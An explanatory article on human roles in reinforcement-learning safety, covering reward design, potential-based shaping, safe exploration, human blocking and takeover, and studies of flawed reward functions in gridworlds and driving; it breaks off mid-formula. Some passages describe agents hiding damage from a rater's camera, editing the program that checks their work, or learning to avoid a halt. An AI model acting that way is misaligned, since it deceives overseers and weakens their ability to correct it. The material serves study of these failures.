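# Human Roles in the Safe Deployment of Reinforcement-Learning Systems

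## The reinforcement-learning loop and the points where people act on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually learns to favour actions that score higher. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs, recommender systems and language models. People can act on this process at many points. They write the rule that produces the scores or assign the scores themselves, and they stop an action before it does damage, take over the controls, or switch the machine off. How much these interventions improve safety depends on how the learning works.

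Take a robot that carries parcels across a university campus. At each moment it has information about its situation, called the state, such as its position, battery level and camera view. It picks an action, such as rolling forward or turning left. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing that policy.

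*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the environment as everything outside the agent. Even a robot's own motors and sensors belong to the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. The computation of the reward is also part of the environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it arbitrarily.

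One reward says little about whether an action was wise, since a good move may cost something now and pay later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first step, r₁ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 values little beyond the immediate reward, and raising γ towards 1 gives distant rewards almost their full weight.

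Suppose the designer, the person who writes the reward function, sets a reward of −1 for each step before delivery, to save battery, and +10 for the step that delivers the parcel. One route crosses a road and delivers on the third step, and the other uses a footbridge and delivers on the fifth. With γ = 0.9, the road gives −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and the footbridge gives about 3.1. An agent trained on this reward will take the road because the reward function doesn't account for traffic.

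The designer can add a penalty of −100 for a collision, which would happen in mid-road on the second step and end the trip. If p is the chance of a collision on each crossing, the expected return of the road drops to 6.2 − 97.2p, and the footbridge has the higher return once p passes about 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, the optimal policy under the designer's rewards is still to take the road, and the robot hits something on one crossing in fifty.

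The true objective is what the people responsible want (parcels delivered, nobody hurt). The written reward is a proxy reward for that objective. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. In the textbook's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Why trial and error is a safety problem

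The calculation above uses a known collision rate p, but the robot starts without that value. If it learns only from its own experience, it must cross the road to estimate p, and at a true rate of 3 per cent it will hit something about once in every 33 crossings.

Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do. A common method, called epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability. Another, R-max, treats untried actions as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither method tries to avoid danger. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) explains that any learner without prior knowledge has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. A helicopter learning to hover through random exploration may crash repeatedly. Sometimes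 the learner can learn from a milder version of the mistake. For example, a robot can learn something about bumping into bicycles by bumping into a padded post. But someone has to supply the post, and the lesson carries over only if the two situations are alike.

The obvious remedy is to give the agent prior knowledge. García and Fernández start their agent from demonstrations of safe but mediocre behaviour and add small random disturbances to it. The agent stores the states it has met, and when a new state is too far from all of them, it treats that state as risky and falls back on the demonstrated behaviour. In their helicopter task, the agent never crashes or improves without disturbances, while large disturbances lead to better manoeuvres but more crashes.

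Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the problem to the assumption, made in nearly all of learning theory, that no single mistake does too much harm. Standard proofs allow any number of errors as long as the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This works if actions have no permanent effects, or if someone resets the environment after each attempt. For irreparable harm, Plaut and colleagues instead score the agent by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks compound. A robot with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each crossing safely has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand.

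The agent may ask a mentor, who answers with the action they would take. In general, this is not enough to prevent catastrophe, because in the worst case any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause one. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn (in a precise technical sense) and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Then the rate of questions and the gap between the agent's record and the mentor's both go to zero as the run gets longer. Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

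All this concerns safety during learning, which is different from the safety of the finished policy. A robot that wrecks bicycles during training may still end up careful. One trained in simulation does no damage while learning, but may later meet a kind of junction that the simulation lacked. Learning can also continue after deployment. In their survey, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) note that developers decide whether a deployed agent goes on learning, keeps a fixed policy or retrains when its surroundings change.

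An agent that keeps learning faces both dangers at once, and they can compound. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that crushes an object while exploring. A revised reset routine then leaves the object where the gripper cannot reach it, and a detector misses the damage and stores the episode as useful experience.

### Where people enter the loop

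Retzlaff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning always involves people, even when the agent eventually works alone. They divide the work into four phases. In development, specialists define the problem and construct the states, actions and reward function. In learning, people give scores, advice, preferences or demonstrations. In evaluation, experts in the task decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or has been solving the wrong problem. In deployment, customers and users decide where the agent works and for what purpose. The phases form a cycle, and after a failed evaluation people may have to return to development and redefine the problem.

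This is a broad sense of involvement, by which a person who chose a dishwasher's programs is "in the loop" when it runs. It helps people find mistakes, such as the design decision that led a robot to take the road instead of the footbridge, but it is less useful for identifying who can still prevent the next collision.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a piece of software, the protocol program, that sits between the agent and its environment. Every state and reward sent to the agent, and every action the agent sends back, passes through this program, which can take input from a person and change any combination of the three signals. Changing the reward lets a person score the agent's behavior by hand, changing the action lets them veto it or, at the extreme, take full control, and changing the state lets them hide confusing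 details. A program that replaces both states and rewards can keep the agent in a simulator until a person judges it ready for the real environment.

The example is a small grid with lava pits, where reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and entering lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program blocks the action and returns the agent's current position with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent never touches the lava and gets no sign that a person intervened. To the agent, the action appears to leave it in place with a large penalty.

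A person can help block bad actions without knowing the environment perfectly. An action's value is the return it leads to if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the person's estimates of value are never off by more than β, and the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The program never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. Any action it allows has a value at most 4β below the best. This limit applies to each action separately, so a robot that takes a slightly bad action at every step can lose more than 4β over a whole trip.

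Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simple paddle game, after adding a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. By the end of 400,000 actions, the agent without blocking played almost as well as the agent with it, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. A program checked the speed because this would have been far too much work for a human. In later experiments with Atari games, a person did this job.

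The scheme treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm. However, this means the agent cannot choose its questions and the person cannot fit advice to what the agent already knows. The scheme also assumes that the person is trying to help and understands how the program will use the answers. Despite these limits, it has a place for each human role. In the table, a rater scores or compares behaviour, and a supervisor watches the agent act and can step in.

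| Role | Signal changed | What the person supplies | When | Cost in attention | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Reward, at its source | A reward function | Before training, and again after a failed evaluation | Heavy at the start, little per step | Maximises the return that the function defines |
| Rater | Reward | Scores or comparisons | During training, live or in batches | One judgement per item | Treats the score as reward, or trains on a reward model that predicts the scores |
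| Supervisor who answers questions | Action | The action he or she would take | When the agent asks | Small per question, large if questions never tail off | Copies the action, there and in similar states |
| Supervisor who blocks | Action, with state and reward | A veto and a safe substitute | Before the action takes effect | Constant watching | Receives a penalty and proposes the action less often |
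| Supervisor who takes over | Action, for a period | Direct control | When the agent errs or gets stuck | Constant watching, plus skilled control | Imitates the corrections, or adds them to its stored experience |
| Supervisor who interrupts | None: the exchange stops | A halt | In an emergency, or to end training | Watching, or answering an alarm | Ideally nothing; it may learn to avoid the halt |

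The demands listed in the attention column determine much of what is practical. Abel and colleagues gave up on human participants because the workload could slow training unacceptably. Their co-author Evans, in the talk *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, treats the rater's time as part of the problem: the agent chooses at each step whether to see its reward, incurs a cost c each time it looks, and maximises total reward minus total cost. For takeovers, *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that most methods leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and perform the correction. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list fatigue, delay and expense as the results, though they are presenting an alternative that does without the operator. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests letting one person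 monitor several robots and step in where the risk is greatest. Fewer takeovers do not prove that people are doing less, because, as Luo and colleagues warn, the effort may have moved to labelling, audits and approvals.

It also matters what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "gate", without whom the system produces no output, from a human "switch", who can change an output that would otherwise go ahead. If the connection to the operator drops, the campus robot waits on the kerb if it needs approval for every crossing, but crosses if the operator can only veto. Baum and Laux add that a person can also set limits in advance, which may be the only way to influence events as fast as emergency braking.

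One employee may do several of these jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a single user who must prevent harm and authorise important actions, and whose responses may also become training data. Luo and colleagues recommend recording each function separately, because otherwise a single intervention can count as a safety measure, a lesson for the robot and evidence about how independently it works.

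### Reliability and manipulability

Reliability is how often human input is correct and arrives in time. A remote supervisor can correctly press the button to block a robot's crossing when a cyclist is coming, but still be too late. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, and the video link and the supervisor's reaction together take two seconds, the robot will already be three metres further on, in the cyclist's path. Correctness varies too. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) models feedback as dependent on the state of the person giving it, including their knowledge and exhaustion. The same applies to skilled control. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots under remote control, treats human takeovers as being of mixed quality from the outset.

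Manipulability is how far the agent's behaviour can change the human input that trains or restrains it. For example, a rater might score each delivery from a photograph that the robot takes at the door. If a parcel has a crushed corner, photographs that happen to show its good side earn higher scores, so the robot learns to photograph that side. It can learn this without a concept of deception, because it can move the camera and its score depends on the picture. Luo and colleagues give a similar case, in which a camera is moved so that a slipping grasp is out of view. They distinguish this, which corrupts what the judge receives, from editing the program that checks the grasp, which corrupts the judge itself.

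Either property can be present without the other. A tired rater who presses the wrong button at random is unreliable, but the robot cannot bias those errors in its favour. The rater with the photographs may score every picture correctly and still train the robot to hide damage. Rest and better pay would help the first rater, while the second needs a camera fixed over the doorstep where the robot cannot move it.

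## Writing a reward function by hand, and the errors experts make

A hand-written reward function gives the same number for the same event however long it is used, so its reliability depends on whether the designer got it right. Many researchers have little practice at designing rewards. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most studies use standard test problems with the reward already supplied, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

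### Why designers add hints

The reward that most faithfully represents a task is often very simple. The campus robot could get 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for everything else. Engineers call such a reward sparse, and it is hard to learn from. A robot that starts by moving at random may wander for days before it reaches the right door. Until then every action earns zero, so the learning algorithm has no information about which actions are better. Designers therefore tend to write a dense reward, which gives feedback at nearly every step, such as a point for each metre travelled towards the door. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping.

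An agent maximises its total reward, including any rewards the designer adds as hints, so the hints can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer that gets a bonus for getting the ball, because enough touches can earn more reward than a goal.

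Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always raise its return by repeating this loop once more before reaching the goal.

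Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper from which the slides take their title, worked out which hints are harmless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The hint for a step from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions add 3 to each forward move and take 3 off each backward one. Going forward and back now costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added any hints.

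To see why this works in general, add up the discounted hints over a whole trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Discounting shrinks the last term towards zero, or the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change it. Because the hints therefore shift the return of every policy by the same amount, they don't change how policies rank, and a policy that is nearly optimal with the hints is nearly optimal without them.

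Potential-based shaping preserves the reward the designer wrote, including any mistakes in it. Before the designer added a collision penalty, the parcel robot's road route had a return of 6.2, against 3.1 for the footbridge. If the starting state has a potential of −3, shaping raises these returns to 9.2 and 6.1. The robot may take less time to learn its way to the door, but the road still has the higher return.

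*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the rewards, other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer can't rule this out without knowing more about how the environment behaves. A designer who rewards being in a good state, rather than improving on the last one, therefore has no guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast between direct and potential-based shaping.

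The designer still has to choose the potential, ideally the true value of each state, meaning the best return available from there. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent, but a rough estimate still helps. In one test, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid where each move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They report that potentials of this kind greatly shortened learning.

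### What thirty trained people wrote

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. These practitioners wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward.

The researchers then watched 30 people do this: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour, received $40, and could win another $10 for one of the ten best agents.

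The task was a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good policy is easy to describe: the agent drinks when thirsty, and otherwise goes to the food and eats.

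Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, would have reproduced the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from them, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants were supposed to write a reward that worked in every layout, so the other 16, or 53 per cent, failed to encode the task.

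Participants could easily miss this when testing by eye. The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and a third of the layouts were hard cases, with food and water in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, a person who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing a hard case.

### Drinking for ever

One participant, P25, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger. This ranking is sensible, because a thirsty agent cannot eat. P25 submitted rewards of 1.0 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1.0 for both. But Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, so the agent never eats and scores 0 out of 200.

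The paper does not include the calculation, but a rough one that ignores discounting and the 200-step limit shows what goes wrong. An agent that stays at the water becomes thirsty about once every 11 steps and drinks immediately, so it averages a reward of roughly (10 × 0.3 − 1.0) / 11 ≈ 0.18 per step.

The agent can instead walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back. The table gives the totals for an average trip on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty.

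| Part of the trip | Reward per step | Steps, food 3 away | Steps, food 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the water and walking to the food (hungry only) | 0.3 | 4 | 10 |
| Eating (neither) | 1.0 | 9 | 9 |
| Thirst arrives (thirsty only) | −0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Walking back (hungry and thirsty) | −1.0 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total reward** | | **6.85 in 17 steps** | **2.65 in 29 steps** |
| **Average per step** | | **0.40** | **0.09** |

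With food 9 steps away, even a successful trip earns only half as much per step as drinking. The agent gets thirsty before it arrives on 27 per cent of trips when the food is 3 steps away and 61 per cent when it is 9 steps away. It then has to turn back without eating, at −1.0 a step. Including these failed trips, seeking food earns about 0.32 a step at the shorter distance and −0.08 at the longer one. Drinking earns 0.18 in both cases, so the same four reward values are right for the task on one board and wrong for it on another.

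Deleting the bonus for being hungry but not thirsty would not have been enough. By the same method, drinking would then earn about −0.09 a step, and seeking food 9 steps away would earn about −0.20, because the penalty for being hungry and thirsty adds up over the long walk back.

P25 rated each situation on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. A mildly good situation that the agent can stay in may yield more total reward than an excellent one that takes a long time to reach. Most participants made the same kind of judgement as P25. 83 per cent talked about how good or bad individual states were, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. People who score an agent by hand tend to be short-sighted in the same way. Noticing the problem did not always prevent it. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the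 agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues take these results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

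A reward can also encode the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They generated 5,196 reward functions for the gridworld and used each to train agents by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training, changed one setting, and ranked them again. The two rankings had little in common, whether the setting was the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). The correlations ran from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

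Some of this is expected, because the discount factor is part of what the agent maximises, so changing it can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. But swapping the algorithm also had a large effect. With the rewards −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, agents using the DDQN algorithm spent an average of 232,055 steps fed over 5,000 episodes, while agents using A2C averaged 107. For both A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards in this test was the plain score, with no shaping.

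Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of them (68 per cent) had overfitted, because a reward they had tried earlier did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of 4 per 200-step episode, so some of the 15 participants' losses may have been fairly small, but others were severe. One participant dropped a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per episode and submitted one that kept them fed for about one step in every five episodes.

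A reward that has worked well is only known to work with the training method it was used with. An engineer who later upgrades a deployed system's algorithm but keeps the same reward may get an agent that behaves differently. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn. The first definition stays fixed, so engineers can still use it to test the agent after they change the second.

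These results all come from one toy problem, and mostly from students who had an hour to work on it. A professional team would have more time and would probably notice an agent that never eats, but real tasks involve far more than four numbers and seldom come with an exact score to check the reward against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a later study in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of someone else. That study used the same gridworld and rewards from Booth and colleagues' data, so it doesn't show whether the error rate carries over to other tasks.

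### Crash risk in published driving rewards

There is evidence of similar errors in autonomous driving, a more serious setting. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, nearly all in simulation. They studied ten closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. They also drew up eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function. Failing any of four of these reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

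| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's crash rate |
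| Learnable loophole | The agent learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No disasters, but one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out something people care about, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms penalise the same harm, such as a collision and the repair bill | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until the agent does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
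| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The hints in these rewards included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. These usually encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian ahead is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints left the best policy unchanged.

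Trial and error can remove some faults. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no disastrous loopholes because designers had noticed those during testing and adjusted the reward. But designers only notice what shows up in a few training runs, so they can miss subtler faults.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could check reward functions from nine of the ten papers, because crashes were impossible in one task, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven, from the paper that introduced the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 for every metre of progress and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracts 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car. On a one-kilometre route, the return is about 501 for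 the crash and 0 for the parked car. Making the crash penalty a million times larger would only lower the crash's return to about 481.

In all nine rewards, a completed trip earned more than a crash, so an agent that could avoid crashing had a reason to. The trained cars therefore didn't necessarily drive into things on purpose. The problem arises when driving is dangerous and the car would do better to stay where it is.

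Knox and colleagues measured this with an indifference point, the level of risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the chance of completing the trip without a crash, the indifference point is the p that satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The 3 per cent collision risk at which the parcel robot's two routes break even is a threshold of the same kind.

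One of the two rewards that ranked the crash below staying parked was for turning at a road junction. It subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and earns 0.8. A crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. Driving and waiting therefore earn the same on average when the probability of a successful crossing is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83, or about five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving earns more than waiting if the car travels more than 0.11 kilometres per collision.

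The other reward was for driving through crowds, and its indifference point was 1.02 kilometres per collision. (The appendix lists the crash's return as −515.71, apparently by mistake. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published result.) Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with a rough estimate of how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per collision. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable.

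That estimate is roughly one collision in 2,000 kilometres. Holding an agent to even this standard with the junction reward would mean raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. The paper does not give this figure, but it follows from the same equation. Designers have a practical reason to avoid such large penalties, because an untrained agent that loses 180,000 points whenever it hits something will soon learn not to move, and will then never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward then still reflects how much risk people would accept.

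The calculations depend on assumptions about route lengths, speeds and collisions, and they leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Still, the gaps are so large that more careful estimates would be unlikely to close them.

These findings cover research from 2017 to 2020 and don't show how companies design rewards today. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found many of the same habits. Many driving rewards still used a collision penalty that the designer had picked by hand, often the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They list nine papers that left out comfort. They also warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may earn a higher reward by crashing into it than by waiting,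 if the penalties for lost time add up to more than the penalty for the crash. The two reviews are not fully independent, since Abouelazm and colleagues take the argument about crashing from Knox and colleagues and cover some of the same reward functions.

Even with better arithmetic, the designer still has to decide what to count. A reward proportional to distance, though a natural choice, gives a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues much prefer the second taxi. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer no longer has to invent weights for delay, damage and injury. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which it uses to weigh small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. But someone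 would still have to decide whose costs to include, since passengers, pedestrians and the taxi company would not all put the same price on a minute's delay.

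## Checking and reinterpreting a written reward

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and tests it in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the tested situations, and remains unsure what the designer wanted in others.

### Reading a reward as evidence

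The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they tested them. An agent that knows both the reward and the test situations can then work backwards to what the designer probably wanted. Every reward in the method is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken or the metres travelled on grass. If w stands for the weights of one candidate for the true reward, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, and M for the test situations, then

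P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's prior probability for the candidate w. φ̃ lists the feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in M, so w·φ̃ is the return this behaviour would earn if w were the true reward. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. At zero, the written reward carries no information, and at high values the designer almost always picks the best reward available. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that a candidate doesn't look likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high return.

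Suppose the designer of the campus robot tested it only in summer, with a reward of −1 for each step before delivery and +10 for the step that delivers. In winter, there is ice on the shortest route. One candidate for the true reward gives 0 for stepping on ice, and another gives −100. No test trip touched ice, so the ice total is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on ice is therefore always multiplied by zero, and the agent's beliefs about ice don't change.

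The agent still has to decide how to act on those beliefs. Without discounting, a three-step route over the ice returns 8 if ice is harmless and −92 if it isn't, while a five-step route on dry pavement returns 6. An agent that gives the −100 candidate a 1 per cent probability expects 7 from the ice and crosses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a sample of candidates from its beliefs and choose the route with the best worst-case return across the sample. That agent takes the pavement, provided the sample includes the −100 candidate. With 100 draws, the sample will miss that candidate 37 per cent of the time.

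Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the agent measures every candidate against its starting position, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If it uses the average behaviour from training instead, it tries to do what it would have done in training. The training baseline worked best in the researchers' trials.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The training maps had no lava and the written reward ignored it, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. An agent that took the reward literally drove through the lava, while the cautious agent went round it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy sensor readings per square, and the researchers fitted the reward to readings from the three familiar terrains. The cautious agent still avoided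 lava, because rewards that give similar values to familiar readings can give very different values to strange ones. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious agent did worse because it was harder to infer a reward when it had to use a weighted sum of the raw readings to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

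The same caution can guard against reward hacking. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The written reward relied on one sensor, although a reward based on the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious agent went to the target that both sensors recognised.

All this depends on the designer being nearly competent, and on the agent's candidate rewards including something close to the true one. If the robot distinguished terrain only by its red, green and blue values, there might be no weighted sum of those three numbers that penalises lava and nothing else. The agent also needs to know which situations the designer considered. In Booth and colleagues' study, participant P25 wrote a reward that works when food is near the water but makes the agent drink for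 ever when it is far away. If the agent is told that P25 considered only boards with food near the water, it will infer that P25 wanted it to eat. But P25 was instructed to cover every board, and an agent that assumed P25 had done so would count drinking for ever as evidence of what P25 wanted.

The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the researchers supplied the rewards themselves or drew them at random. They also modeled designers' errors as independent accidents, whereas most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same kind of mistake. Another drawback is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that the agent will eventually have to ask the designer questions.

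### Finding the situations where a reward fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) moves those questions earlier, to the development stage. The system starts with the same beliefs about the true reward, then proposes a new situation and shows the designer the behavior that the current reward produces there. The designer revises the reward, the system updates its beliefs, and the process repeats.

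The system picks the situation M′ from which it expects to learn most:

f(M′) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's answer on M′)]

H(w), the entropy of its beliefs, measures how uncertain it is about the true weights. The second term is the uncertainty it expects to have left after seeing the designer's revision. A situation scores close to zero when all plausible rewards recommend the same behaviour, because the revision wouldn't distinguish between them. A high score means plausible rewards disagree about what to do, so the current reward has a good chance of being wrong there.

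He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car merges into the left lane among traffic cones and other cars. The reward had six terms, including speed, distance to other cars and control effort. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, had ten minutes to get to know these terms, then designed rewards over four rounds with each of three ways of choosing the next situation: the information measure, random choice, and a rule that picked the most crowded roads. With three random starting points, this made 36 designs.

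The researchers compared the results by counting violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The rewards designed with the information measure led to the fewest violations, on average, in situations that the designers had not seen. The crowded roads were less useful than their apparent difficulty suggested, because earlier revisions had usually dealt with that kind of difficulty and the rule kept proposing similar scenes. Some of the most informative situations were fairly empty roads.

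Several of the failures that the experts rated as most serious, such as near misses, broke none of the seven violation rules. Tailgating doesn't break any of them either. He and Dragan describe searching only for rule violations as common practice in industry, but an engineer who did so would not have found these failures.

The system can only propose situations from the collection it has. If no simulated road has ice, it will never propose an icy one, and He and Dragan warn that a large gap between development and deployment leaves the robot exposed to failures nobody anticipated. Each proposal also takes a lot of computation, because the computer must plan a trip for every sampled reward in every candidate situation. This was practical here because the car's dynamics were simple.

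### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can also check a reward without training anything. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the designer computes the return of each example, and the two rankings should match. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turns the degree of match into a number:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

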